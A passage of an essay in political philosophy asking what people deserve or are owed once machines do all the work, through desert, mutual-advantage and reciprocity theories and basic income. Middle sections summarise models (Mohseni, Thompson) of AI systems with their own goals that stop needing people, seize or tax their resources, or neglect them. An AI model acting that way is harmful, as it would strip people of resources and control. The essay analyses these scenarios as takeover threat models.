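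Behrle thinks this is too unequal, because all 100 built the house equally and nobody's marginal product includes any credit for it. The house multiplies everybody's wheat by the same factor, so one might object that it cancels out and ten to one is right. He replies that the house matters almost as much to the good farmer's 1,000 bushels as she does, since 990 of them would be lost without it and all 1,000 without her. If the builders as a group get about half the credit for each worker's bushels and share it equally, she gets about 555 bushels and the others about 105 each, which is still unequal at a little over five to one.

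He argues that real economies resemble the house. A television is worth something as a television only if there are shops, payment systems, trucks, electricity and programs to watch. If everyone in any one of those trades stopped work, the value that a television engineer adds would fall to zero. An investment analyst's spreadsheets would likewise be worthless without the economy around them.

The analyst could reply that other people's productivity also depends on her, so she should get credit for what she adds to it. Behrle answers that one person's effect on everyone else's productivity is usually tiny. If all road crews quit, the result would be a disaster, but the individual effects of their members would add up to far less than the total loss. Most of the gain from working together therefore remains after each person has received credit. He calls this surplus manna from heaven and argues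 that nobody can object, on grounds of contribution, to sharing it equally or using it to give everyone enough.

He also rejects the Shapley value as a way to justify large inequalities. Calculating the analyst's Shapley value would require estimating what she would add as the first person in the economy, or the thousandth. In an economy that small, there would be no investment analysis for her to do.

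Full automation weakens this argument's support for the 95. In present economies, the argument supports both a criticism of high earners and a claim for low earners, because low earners are among the people high earners depend on. In the 100-person society, the machines don't depend on the 95, so the 95 could no longer say that the owners couldn't produce without them. Behrle regards that claim as one of the basic assumptions of trade unionism.

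The criticism of high earners still applies, however. If a well-paid engineer cannot take full credit for a difference that depends on thousands of other people, an owner can hardly take full credit for the output of machines that other people designed and that now repair one another. The people whose writing trained the AI also have the kind of claim Behrle describes, since none of them could have made the model possible alone.

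### Owning a machine and producing with it

The table above credited the owner with everything her machines made, but the result changes if she and the machine are counted as separate contributors. If the machine runs without her, it adds 100 whether it is counted before or after her, and she adds 0. She gets a positive value only if the machine cannot run without her permission, in which case each has a value of 50. But her permission is necessary only because property law requires it. A claim based on that requirement is a claim of entitlement, and it can't show that she would deserve the goods regardless of the law.

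Suppose one of the five owners dies and leaves his machines to his two-month-old daughter. The machines make as much as before. If owning them were the same as producing, she would be among the most productive people alive. She may well be entitled to the income, but it is not a reward for anything she has done.

Owners deserve some reward if they saved for years to buy the first machines, risked losing everything, or picked a project that others thought hopeless. It is less clear that they deserve an indefinite return. If an owner went without 500 units to build a machine that now yields 4,000 a year indefinitely, her sacrifice and risk might justify paying her back several times over, but at some point she will have received that much, and the machine will keep producing after that.

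Inventors have a better case than investors, because some of them made everyone else more productive. Behrle discusses this objection to his view in terms of entrepreneurs, and replies that an invention raises productivity only where many other groups are there to build, power and use it. An inventor may still deserve a great deal, but what she deserves doesn't pass to her heirs, because the achievement was hers. Once machines make the inventions too, no new human inventors will earn such a claim.

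The remaining people who might deserve a share are those of the past, who discovered most of what the machines' designers knew. According to Behrle, the philosopher David Alm adds up the differences that all workers, living and dead, have made to output and treats each person's contribution as a fraction of the sum, so the living deserve less than the whole of what they produce. Behrle thinks this wrongly assumes that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that one person has less of it whenever somebody else has some. He argues that someone else's contribution can reduce only a person's claim to a limited stock of goods, and only if the other contributor also has a claim to those goods, which the dead do not. If he is right, the machines' owners don't have to share with dead contributors, but they still have to show that they produced the goods.

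### From undeserved to unowed

Suppose, then, that the 95 deserve nothing on the basis of contribution. Two further conclusions may look as if they follow, and neither does.

The fact that people produce nothing doesn't settle what they deserve, because contribution is only one basis for desert. Diners who are poisoned deserve compensation and a sick child deserves care, even if they have contributed nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an athlete who trains for years, only for the organizers to cancel the competition. No rule gives her a right to compete, yet she seems to have deserved the chance. Someone who spent ten years training as a radiologist just before machines took over the job is in a similar position. Neither example establishes that everyone who produces nothing deserves a lifelong income, and a person born after full automation has lost no career.

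The other is that society may deny them a share. As Napoletano points out, facts about desert don't in general establish facts about rights, or vice versa. To get from "the 95 don't deserve the goods" to "the 95 may go without", we need another premise, either that desert is the only ground for a share or that somebody else deserves the goods more. The first restates the contribution premise. The second requires the owners to deserve 4,000 units each, and according to the arguments so far, they don't.

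A theory of desert can even favor equal shares if it is about the ratios between people's shares rather than the amounts. If each person deserves the amount that her own labour adds, each of the 100 people deserves 1 unit, and more than 99% of the output is undeserved. On a comparative view, people's shares should stand in the same ratio as their contributions. All 100 people's labour is worth the same, so their shares should be equal, and 200 units each satisfies this as well as 1 unit each. Hurka, in *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic*, argues that the best theory of economic desert gives such patterns a larger role than theories of moral desert or punishment do. An owner could avoid this result by counting her machines' work as hers, but owning them doesn't justify that by itself. She could also rely on entitlement instead of desert, but that would be a different argument, about how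 anyone came to own the machines and what went into them.

### Machines as claimants

Applying the contribution premise impartially would mean giving the 20,000 units to the machines, because they did the work. Most people find this absurd, presumably because they think a claim to a share requires more than output, such as having interests or being responsible for what one does. The 95 unproductive people have both, so the reason for refusing the machines a share is that the machines lack something these people have.

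*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) argues that an AI system could be a person in the political sense without feeling anything. It starts from Rawls's view that someone counts as a full member of society if they have two capacities: a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms and act from them, and a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of what is worthwhile. The paper argues that neither capacity requires consciousness. A system could be reliably committed to fair rules even when breaking them would benefit it, and could devote itself to, say, scientific research, for which it would need money and computing power.

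They then imagine such systems working alongside people and following all the rules. When the proceeds are divided, the people say the systems will get nothing, because they have no feelings and so don't really understand anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that "you may put in but you cannot take out" is not a term of cooperation at all. The systems did their part despite supposedly lacking real understanding, and nothing they could do would prove that they understood.

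The machines' claim to a fair share rests on the two capacities rather than on their work, though the work makes their exclusion look worse. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that, for Rawls, a fair share doesn't strictly depend on having contributed. The 95 have those capacities too, so anyone who accepts this reasoning for machines has no obvious way to reject it for people who have lost their jobs.

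Giving shares to artificial persons would raise further problems, because a system might split into any number of copies and later merge them. If one ran as 9,900 copies and each counted as a person, an equal share of the 20,000 units would fall from 200 units to 2, far below the 12 that a decent life requires. Partly because of such differences, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that artificial persons would have valid claims but not the same claims as human beings, and that political philosophy would need new principles to fit both. They don't believe that any current system has the two capacities, or that future systems will develop them by accident.

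Llorca Albareda (2025), in *The Ethical Paradox of Automation*, reaches a more drastic conclusion from a different starting point. His research group summarizes the premises in FiloLab's *Publicación* (2025), and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human work is structurally bad for people.
2. Automating all of it would be better than automating some of it.
3. Automating all of it requires AI that is conscious and highly rational.
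4. It is wrong to use conscious, highly rational beings as mere instruments.
5. So full automation would be good for people, but the only way to achieve it is wrong.

The paradox depends on the premise that full automation requires conscious machines. Noema's *The Hidden Value In The Human-AI Arrangement* describes bundling intelligence with consciousness as a conceptual error, and it is hard to see why a machine would have to feel anything to do bookkeeping or lay bricks. The premise is most plausible for affective care, if that requires sharing another person's feelings. A society could then avoid the paradox by leaving that care to people and automating everything else.

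A society could also try paying the machines. Employing someone on terms they can refuse is different from using them as a mere instrument, and a conscious system that freely worked for a fair share would not obviously be a victim. But builders who can shape what a system wants could make one that never refuses, so its consent might not prove much. And if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, a system with no feelings could still be a person, so to avoid the problem builders would have to leave out the two capacities as well as consciousness.

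The opposing view is that machines deserve nothing, however much they produce. To deserve an income, a machine must be able to benefit from it, and a system with no interests can't. The machine must also be responsible for its work, and a system that does what its training made it do arguably isn't.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer both points. Upbringing shapes people's values too, and nobody concludes that people have no values of their own. An artist who cares only about her work, and not about her own happiness, still has interests, because her life can go well or badly by her own standards. The answer about upbringing is stronger. The artist has feelings, so her case can't show that things could go well or badly for something that has none. Feinberg allowed that things other than persons can be deserving, and people do say that a beautiful old city deserves to be preserved, but they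 don't say that it deserves to be paid.

The skeptics are probably right that the machines that exist now can't deserve anything, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't claim otherwise. But this doesn't mean that the owners deserve what the machines contribute. Similarly, if a river turns a mill wheel, the miller doesn't come to deserve the river's part of the flour just because the river can't deserve it.

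## Mutual advantage: justice as a bargain between parties who need each other

The five owners could stop claiming that they deserve 4,000 units each and still deny that they owe the other 95 people anything. On the mutual-advantage view, they owe those people justice only if dealing fairly with them benefits the owners more than ignoring them, and under full automation it may not.

### Hume's conditions for justice

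In *Of Justice*, a chapter of a 1751 book, Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful. To show this, he imagines situations in which rules of property would do no good.

Property would be pointless under complete abundance, because nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours, just as nobody divides up the air. It would also be pointless in desperate scarcity, since after a shipwreck people may take whatever keeps them alive, and in a world where everyone cared as much about strangers as about themselves. Justice therefore belongs to the conditions in between, where goods are moderately scarce and people are moderately generous. John Rawls later called these conditions the circumstances of justice.

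Hume also makes justice depend on power. He imagines a species of rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment. The "laws of humanity" would require people to give them "gentle usage", but justice would require nothing, and the creatures could own only what people let them keep. Living with them would not count as society, which for Hume "supposes a degree of equality".

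The 95 are as clever as the owners, so any such weakness would come from the machines. A strike would reduce the owners' output by less than half a percent. A riot might harm them much more, unless machines also guard the factories, as they would under full automation, which covers policing and soldiering as well as baking. If the guards obey the owners, the 95 are in much the same position as Hume's creatures. If the machines have goals of their own and obey nobody, all 100 people, including the owners, are in that position.

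Hume knew that people could abuse the comparison. He writes that Europeans felt so superior to American Indians that they imagined themselves in this position and threw off all restraints of justice, "and even of humanity". He also thought that men everywhere had the strength to keep women in subjection, but that women usually won a share of rights by charming individual men. Some of the 95 will be cousins or lovers of the owners and may do well in the same way, but the rest would need some other protection.

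Automation might remove scarcity too. If machines made food and housing as plentiful as air, people would no longer need rules for dividing them. But the 100-person society is not that rich. If its five owners take everything, they have more than they can use while the other 95 people are in the position of shipwreck survivors, so both of Hume's extremes exist at once. Hume doubts that anyone would call it a crime to divide bread equally in a famine, even by force, and he approves of governments that open private granaries in less urgent shortages. He was thinking of shortages that threaten a whole society. Still, if property has authority only because it is useful, it is hard to see what authority it has when it starves 95 people out of 100.

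His case against equal shares also depends on usefulness. He admits that inequality takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich, but he thinks enforced equality would discourage skill and industry and leave everyone poor. Once machines do the work, enforced equality would have little human industry to discourage. His other worry, that enforcing equality takes a dangerous amount of power, would remain.

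### Agreement among people who can help each other

In another of Hume's examples, two farmers could each bring in more of their crop if they helped each other in turn. Whoever gets help first may not return it, so neither helps and both lose part of the harvest. Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1986) builds a general theory on cases like this. When each person pursues her own interest directly, the result is often worse for everyone than some available alternative. Gauthier holds that morality consists of the limits on self-interest that rational people would agree to in order to reach the better result. The extra benefit from keeping to those limits is the cooperative surplus.

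This theory is attractive partly because it can give even a selfish person a reason to be fair. But suppose one farmer buys a machine that does the whole harvest. Although he could still help his neighbour, she can no longer help him, so they have no surplus to bargain over.

Gauthier admitted that under his theory animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality" (quoted in Sugden 2019, *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*). Vallentyne explains that, in Gauthier's view, they offer others no benefit beyond what those others could get for themselves. Under full automation that would be true of almost everyone. Gauthier told readers who found such results repugnant to trust theory rather than intuition, and asked what weight an intuition can have "if morality is to fit within the domain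 of rational choice" (quoted in Van Schoelandt 2022, *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*).

Many philosophers object that a theory is not a proper theory of justice if it denies the benefits of justice to people who cannot contribute. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, calls this the Vulnerability Objection. The usual test case is severe disability. Vanderschraaf defends mutual advantage and replies that the objection assumes a further rule, that only contributors may receive a share. He thinks the theory can do without this rule.

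His later book *Strategic Justice* supports this reply with a game, which Eriksson (2022) explains in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*. People meet repeatedly in pairs. One of them, the provider, has a good to divide. The other is either active, and can destroy the good if the offer is too low, or inactive, and can do nothing. The roles change at random. Everyone offers half to partners with a clean record and nothing to partners who have cheated, so a provider who short-changes an inactive partner is offered nothing later. Providers benefit from this rule because they will sometimes be inactive themselves. Even a provider who only meets inactive partners gains from it if she is inactive more than about 29% of the time.

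Eriksson objects that providers would do even better under a rule that leaves out anyone who is permanently and recognizably unable to provide, because the same amount would be shared among fewer people. Self-interested people would therefore have no reason to punish someone for excluding those who can't provide.

The number of people who can't contribute also makes a great difference, as a simpler game of Sugden's can show. Workers take up a collection whenever one of them is sick, and anyone who refuses to pay loses the right to help until they pay again. Sugden thinks such a scheme can survive if it also covers a few people who can never pay. Suppose each of 100 people is sick for one week in every 100, one at a time. Over that period, the scheme looks like this to a person who pays:

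| Who the scheme covers | Contributions she makes | Contributions she receives | She gains if a contribution helps the sick person more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 5 of whom cannot pay | 99 | 94 | 1.05 times what it costs her |
| 100 people, 95 of whom cannot pay | 99 | 4 | about 25 times what it costs her |
| Only the 5 who can pay | 4 | 4 | what it costs her |

Covering five people who can't pay is a small burden that others might accept out of habit or sympathy, but covering 95 is a bad bargain unless help is worth enormously more than it costs. The owners might not need the scheme, because machines could nurse them.

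Van Schoelandt distinguishes three charges against mutual advantage: that it cannot protect vulnerable people, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game is a reply only to the first. Van Schoelandt concedes the second but argues that a theory of justice doesn't have to guarantee protection. How likely protection is depends on circumstances, and full automation is among the worst circumstances for it.

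### Duties of humanity

Sugden thinks the Vulnerability Objection misreads Hume. For Hume, "justice" is just the customary name for rules about property, trade and promises. People also have duties of humanity, which can be equally strict. A father's duty to care for his children is as binding as a debtor's duty to repay, and a rich man has a moral obligation to give people in need "a share of his superfluities". Sugden points out that in Hume's Britain every parish had a legal duty to support its destitute, and paid for it with a tax on property. On this reading, justice differs from humanity in the psychological origin of the feeling of obligation, not in how strong the obligation is or whether the law enforces it.

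If Sugden is right, the five owners could have a strict, enforceable duty to keep the 95 out of want. That would improve on charity, but a duty to relieve need might support only the floor of 12 units and gives no reason for 200. Someone must also be able to enforce it. Parish relief didn't depend on each taxpayer's kindness, because the law could make him pay. In Hume's story of the weaker species, nobody can compel the lords, and their own "compassion and kindness" are the only check on them. Sugden prefers Hume's earlier *Treatise*, which doesn't contain that story, and he does not see why it would matter whether helping the vulnerable counts as justice. But it would matter a good deal to the 95 if the owners' compassion ran out.

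In *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, Estlund (2016) questions whether justice stops applying when its usual circumstances disappear. He separates the conditions in which people need rules of justice, those in which such rules will emerge, and those in which the standard of justice applies. Suppose several people each have a dying parent, and there is only one dose of the cure. None of them is wrong to want it badly, and even if there is no rule about who gets it, there is still a question about what would be fair. Estlund thinks justice can apply whenever interests or beliefs put people at odds, but he grants that it does not apply when nothing puts them at odds.

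On this view, great inequality of power can't make justice irrelevant, though complete abundance could. The owners and the 95 want the same 20,000 units, however helpless the 95 are. If the owners can block every rule that would leave them with less, that explains why no fair rule will emerge, but it doesn't show that "owners take all" is fair or that fairness doesn't apply to it. Estlund believes that justice can require arrangements that aren't to everyone's advantage, but he doesn't argue for that in the essay. His distinction therefore removes one reason for denying the 95 a claim, but doesn't establish that they have a claim.

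He also suggests that once a society has settled what justice requires, the standard can still apply for some time after people stop following it. Suppose the 100 had set up a tax-funded floor while everyone's work still mattered. If they dropped it once the machines arrived, they would be acting unjustly, and could not excuse themselves by saying that the conditions for justice no longer held.

### How much dependence is enough

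A stronger party may need a weaker one a little, but not enough to make supporting it worthwhile. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates where that threshold lies in a bargain between people and AI. The model assumes only that AI systems act as if they pursued goals, which may differ from people's, whether or not the systems have an inner life.

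The two parties divide one unit of resources, of which people get a share x. People's benefit from it is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so sx was also 1. If AI makes resources 10 times as productive, people reach the same benefit with x = 0.1. They need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before.

With human help, the AI produces κ × (1 − x) of whatever it wants, where κ is its capability. Without people it keeps all the resources but produces only κ × θ. The number θ measures its independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them at all. If the AI does not care about people and conflict costs it nothing, it gains from a deal only when

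κ × (1 − x) > κ × θ, which means x < 1 − θ.

People gain only if x is more than 0.1, so both sides can gain only while θ is below 0.9. An AI that would produce 1,000 units with all the resources and full human help shows how this works:

| Independence (θ) | Output without people | Output if people get a tenth | Does the AI gain from dealing with them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 900 | Yes |
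| 0.8 | 800 | 900 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 950 | 900 | No |
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | No |

Capability cancels out of the inequality, so whether an AI has a reason to pay people depends on whether it needs them, not on how powerful it is. The limit of 0.9 also holds only if keeping people able to work takes no more than a tenth of the resources. If it took a fifth, the limit would be 0.8.

Even below the limit, people may do badly. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if talks failed, which may be less than they had before AI, since they might lose land or energy to it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and a twentieth of the resources is enough to keep people working, they may get only that twentieth, which is half of what they need. Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of settings. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of them, but when the AI did not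 care about people, bargaining led to such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the settings and are not probabilities.

Comparative advantage does not remove the limit, because what people add must still be worth more than the share they need. If AI systems compete for human help, the human share can rise, but no higher than 1 − θ. Competition among people lowers the share, because an AI that can get the same help from several groups can make them underbid each other.

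In the 100-person society, the machines can produce 20,000 of a possible 20,095 units without the 95 non-owners, so in Mohseni's terms the owners' independence is about 0.995. The owners would pay at most 1 unit for each non-owner's work, far less than a decent life requires.

### Threats and care

The 95 might also get a share by threatening to do damage. Some philosophers count restraint as a contribution. In Eriksson's example, two musicians cannot practise at the same time, so each contributes by staying quiet while the other plays. The 95 could likewise contribute by leaving the machines alone. But Eriksson notes that self-interested people will reward such restraint only in proportion to the harm it spares them.

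Mohseni's model allows for this by giving the AI a cost of conflict. A fully independent AI that doesn't care about people will leave them better off than before only if they could destroy more than a tenth of its output. If the damage people can do stays the same while the AI grows more capable, the share of output they could destroy shrinks towards zero. Giving each of the 95 people 12 units a year would cost the five owners 1,140 units, and the labour they got in return would be worth 95. So the owners do better to pay if refusing would lead to more than 1,045 units of damage, about 5% of output. An angry crowd could easily do that much damage to unguarded factories, but probably not to factories defended by machines.

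A share won this way would be real but probably not just. Van Schoelandt quotes Rawls's objection that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". Mohseni also does not count it as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

If an AI neither needs nor fears people, they can rely only on its care for them. Mohseni represents this care as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human benefit rather than its own goal. If people need a tenth of the resources, the weight must be above 0.61 for a fully independent AI with a capability of 10, and above 0.99 for one with a capability of 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure each side's benefit. The continued rise towards 1 depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that as it becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth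 ever more to it, without limit, compared with what the unit is worth to people. A much lower weight would be enough if the AI's goals could be satisfied. The 0.9 limit on exchange does not depend on this assumption.

The prediction that exchange will fail depends on AI becoming steadily more independent, which Mohseni assumes but does not prove. If new tasks for people keep appearing, AI may never reach the limit. Under full automation as defined here, AI's independence would be very close to 1.

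If AI remains a tool, the group that controls it is the stronger party, and the outcome depends on how much that group cares about everyone else. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, this elite stays better off than before until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The other 95% need a care weight of 0.81 to stay better off when the AI is only half independent. The two groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the majority had the elite's advantages, it would need no care when the AI is half independent.

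Care may also be hard to sustain under competition. In Mohseni's model, AI systems that keep more resources spread faster, so a system that leaves people a tenth of its resources loses ground to one that leaves them nothing, unless the selfish system's expected penalty is at least a tenth of its resources. If the chance of catching it is one in two, the penalty must be at least a fifth. The same would be true of owners who reinvest what they keep. An owner who feeds 20 neighbours falls behind one who feeds none, so competition from the least generous owner would constantly press the others to give up what Hume called gentle usage.

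### Would a stronger party restrain itself?

Self-interest sometimes makes the powerful hold back even when nobody can punish them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this idea to an AI that is far more capable than any human, gives no weight to human welfare, and wants something people produce, such as zinc. If people can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the AI trades. If they can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes less than it could so that they will stay.

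If people are trapped, the AI can behave like an autocrat who expects to rule for a long time. It can take everything now, after which people produce little, or it can tax them every year. Taxing is better for it if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gets by taking everything once, s is what it can take each year after that, T is the yearly tax, and δ is the value to it today of one unit next year. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, it taxes if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay in advance, because people could refuse to produce more than they need for themselves, and it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires people to be unable to punish or escape an AI that is also impatient.

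Punishment aside, this protection depends on people producing something that the AI would rather not make for itself. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI has better uses for its computing power than mining zinc. But that would give it a reason to tax people only if they produced more than they consumed. Even on a bare survival diet, the 95 would consume more than they produced, so a ruler would have to subsidize its taxpayers and would not be worried by a threat to stop working.

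Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them but might still harm them, for example by polluting. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could pay with. Mohseni describes a closer parallel in biology, the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*. Its ancestors depended on mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, but it lost them after acquiring another way to do an essential job.

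Where Thompson's argument works, it explains restraint but doesn't show that anyone has a claim to it. Thompson extends it to slavery, where a patient master would provide food, education and medical care as long as these raised output. The slaves would be better off than under an impatient master, but nobody would say they had received justice.

### Self-interest and justice

Defenders of mutual advantage can make a better case by placing the bargain before the machines arrived, when the owners still needed everyone else and the others could have blocked the change. The 95 were then making 20 units each, so they had no reason to accept less. Giving them that much would take only 1,900 of the 20,000 units and leave the owners far richer than before. In Mohseni's two-stage version of the model, people stop the development of more independent AI if they expect a worse deal afterwards. Both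 sides can lose as a result, and a credible promise would prevent that.

Keeping the promise is harder, because once the owners no longer need the 95, self-interest gives them no reason to pay. A follower of Gauthier could answer that the deal as a whole benefited the owners, and that reason requires people to keep such deals. If so, mutual advantage supports a claim to at least 20 units, but only for people who were in a position to bargain. Their grandchildren would have to inherit the claim, and if a society automated without any agreement, there would be no claim to inherit.

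Mohseni's result concerns which deals a self-interested party would accept, and Mohseni notes that someone applying a standard of fair division might judge the outcomes differently. The result refutes mutual advantage as a theory of justice only if one adds the premise that the owners would wrong the 95 by letting them starve. Gauthier's advice to trust theory over intuition is meant to exclude that premise. That advice was easier to follow when the theory excluded a minority. Under full automation, the theory would cover little more than how five owners treat one another, and the 95 would have lost their claims only because the owners acquired better equipment. Most people will find it easier to believe that the theory is wrong, or at best incomplete, than that the 95 have no claim.

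The theory would not give the owners what they want either. If the 95 gain nothing from the rules of property, mutual advantage gives them no duty to respect those rules. Gauthier might reply that the owners bring their property to the bargain. Vanderschraaf, in a passage Eriksson quotes, answers that secure property is part of what people gain by cooperating. If he is right, only force keeps the 95 from the machines, and the owners could not complain of injustice if the 95 took them.

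## Fair reciprocity: people who will not work and people who cannot

On the mutual-advantage view, the 95 lose their claims because the owners can do without them. Supporters of fair reciprocity set a gentler condition. They are willing to treat other people fairly as long as those people would do the same, and they ask whether someone does her part rather than whether they gain from dealing with her. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, credits this middle position between self-interest and strict impartiality to Allan Gibbard, who found it in Rawls.

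Suppose a village clears its road of snow by hand. A strong man shifts ten barrows in an hour, and his elderly neighbour shifts two. If reciprocity means returning equal value, he has earned five times as much as she has. If it means doing one's part, they are even, because each has put in an hour. A third villager has a broken leg and shifts nothing, and a fourth stays in bed because he dislikes the cold. Under the first meaning there is no difference between these two, since neither moved any snow, but under the second only the villager with the broken leg is excused.

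Stuart White argued in a 1997 essay, reprinted in the anthology *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013), that egalitarians should understand reciprocity as asking everyone for a similar amount of socially useful work. He would measure that work in hours, with allowances for how hard it is and for any handicap. He rejects strict proportion between what people put in and what they take out because it rewards luck in natural ability. A modest version of his view, which he calls baseline reciprocity, asks for a decent minimum of work in return for a decent minimum income.

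This helps people who produce very little, because under White's rule low output doesn't count against a person who has done her bit.

### Rawls and the surfers

Rawls thought of society as a system of cooperation, and he worked out his principles for people who take a full part in it throughout their lives. Such people are willing to work and share the burdens of social life if the terms are fair. His difference principle allows an inequality only if the worst-off group does at least as well under it as under any alternative. He compared groups using an index of goods such as income, wealth and powers.

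Rawls's index of primary goods does not include work. Someone who surfs all day and has very little income therefore seems to belong to the worst-off group, and the difference principle would direct money to him. In 2001, Rawls suggested adding leisure to the index. If the standard working day is eight hours, a worker has 16 hours of leisure and a surfer has 24. Rawls proposed treating the extra eight hours as equal in value to everything the worst-off full-time workers receive. People who surf all day off Malibu would then be no worse off than those workers, and would have to find a way to support themselves.

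Hawaii had already acted on a similar feeling in 1971, when it introduced a one-year residency requirement for welfare, aimed at hippies who came for the beaches. A state senator, Wadsworth Yee, said there must be "no parasites in paradise".

Rawls added that a society which counts leisure in this way must make sure that opportunities for fruitful work are generally available. A surfer who turns down useful work is in a different position from one who is offered none, and under full automation hardly anyone would have such an opportunity. Automation would also reduce the surfer's extra leisure, which equals the standard working day. If that day shrank to two hours, he would have two extra hours. If nobody worked, he would have none, and Rawls would have nothing to count against his low income.

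### The exploitation objection

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no test of means and no duty to work. White's 1997 essay states the main moral objection to it, which in steps comes to this:

1. Anyone who willingly enjoys the benefits of social cooperation ought to do a reasonable share of the work, if able.
2. A UBI that is high enough to live on lets able people enjoy those benefits without doing any work.
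3. People who do this take unfair advantage of those who work. In other words, they exploit them.
4. A policy that makes such exploitation possible is unjust.
5. So a UBI that is high enough to live on is unjust.

The objection applies only to able people who choose not to contribute. In a 2001 essay in the same anthology, Elizabeth Anderson explains why that choice matters. Everyone depends on others in childhood, illness and old age, and some people do so all their lives. Social insurance gives each person a right to support if she is willing to support others when she can. Anderson doubts that such a contract could last if the state advertised a payment as a way for able people to live in idleness.

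White thought the objection largely doesn't apply to an income paid out of the value of land and oil, because reciprocity governs the benefits of cooperation and nobody produced these resources in their natural state. He applied the same reasoning to some machines. Suppose five people on a desert island work together for ten years and then all die at once. Five newcomers arrive and find the machines they built. A newcomer who takes a fifth of the machines and declines to work with the others is not living off her companions, because none of them made the machines.

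In 1997 White thought these sources would fund only a small income. Philippe Van Parijs had estimated that inheritances and gifts came to 10–15% of national income, and no tax could collect all of that. In the 100-person society, these sources would fund almost any income. The machines make more than 99% of the output, and once the generation that built them has died, they are in the same position as the machines on the island. The objection would then apply only to the few units that living people add.

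In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income*, White later found the case for a UBI stronger. He kept the reply about inherited assets and added two more. First, he weighs free-riding against other unfairness that a UBI might reduce. Second, he considers reciprocity across the whole society, where a UBI would also go to people, such as unpaid carers, who now contribute without reward. White thinks the three replies together make a powerful answer to the objection, though he allows that justice might supply other reasons for attaching conditions.

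Karl Widerquist points out in *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income* that a UBI gives everyone the same option not to work, so the people who use it have no special privilege. This does not quite show that using the option is fair. When four people share a flat, any of them can leave the dishes to the others, but one who always does so is still being unfair. Widerquist's other point is harder to answer. Most societies already apply the rule that those who don't work don't eat, but they exempt people who own enough property. If reciprocity supports the rule, it should apply to them too, and in the 100-person society it would apply first to the five owners.

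### Scarce jobs as assets

Van Parijs denies that surfers on a basic income live off anyone's labour. His 1991 essay starts from the idea that justice is about real freedom, meaning the means to pursue whatever one thinks is a good life, and that people with the least of it have priority. He imagines two equally talented people, Crazy and Lazy, who each receive an equal plot of land. Crazy wants a high income and needs more land. Lazy, who wants a quiet life, would give up his plot for part of what Crazy grows on it. If they may trade, Lazy ends up with an income and no land, and the arrangement favors neither of them. Van Parijs concludes that everyone has a right to a basic income equal to their share of the value of society's external resources, paid for by those who use them.

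Because land and inheritances would raise too little, Van Parijs adds jobs to the list of resources. Employers often pay more than they need to fill a post, because replacing staff is costly or because well-paid workers shirk less. Other people would do the same work for less but can't get it. Van Parijs calls this excess pay an employment rent. He gives everyone a right to an equal share of the available jobs, and whoever doesn't use her share may claim its value in cash. On this view, people with attractive jobs, including Van Parijs himself, take more than their fair share of resources.

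White replies that jobs, unlike land, exist only where people cooperate, and that they are worth having because they give access to what other people produce. The rent from a job is therefore a benefit of cooperation, and an able person who wants part of it should contribute.

Gijs Van Donselaar (2009) objects that a right to sell what one never meant to use can turn people into parasites. If Lazy wants to farm one of four plots of land and Crazy wants to farm the other three, both can have what they want. But if the law gives them two plots each and lets them trade, Crazy has to rent her third plot from Lazy. By Van Donselaar's test, Lazy is then a parasite, because Crazy would be better off if he did not exist and he would be worse off if she did not. A surfer who would refuse any job but collects rent on his share of the jobs seems to be a parasite by the same test.

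This last argument is persuasive about the surfer, but it depends heavily on jobs being scarce. Van Parijs's comparison with land is a good one when many people want jobs and can't have them, because those who have jobs are keeping something from the rest. But nobody is keeping the surfer out if there are enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

### A limit on what others owe

So far, reciprocity has meant a duty that people take on by accepting benefits. Lister argues that it also limits other duties. One person's duty to share fairly with another depends on reasonable assurance that the other would share fairly too, if able. The difference matters because, as Lister (2020) observes in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, people could escape a duty that came only from accepting benefits by asking to give up the benefits. To be effective, the objection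 to UBI must therefore be that other people's duty to share with the surfer lapses when he would not share with them.

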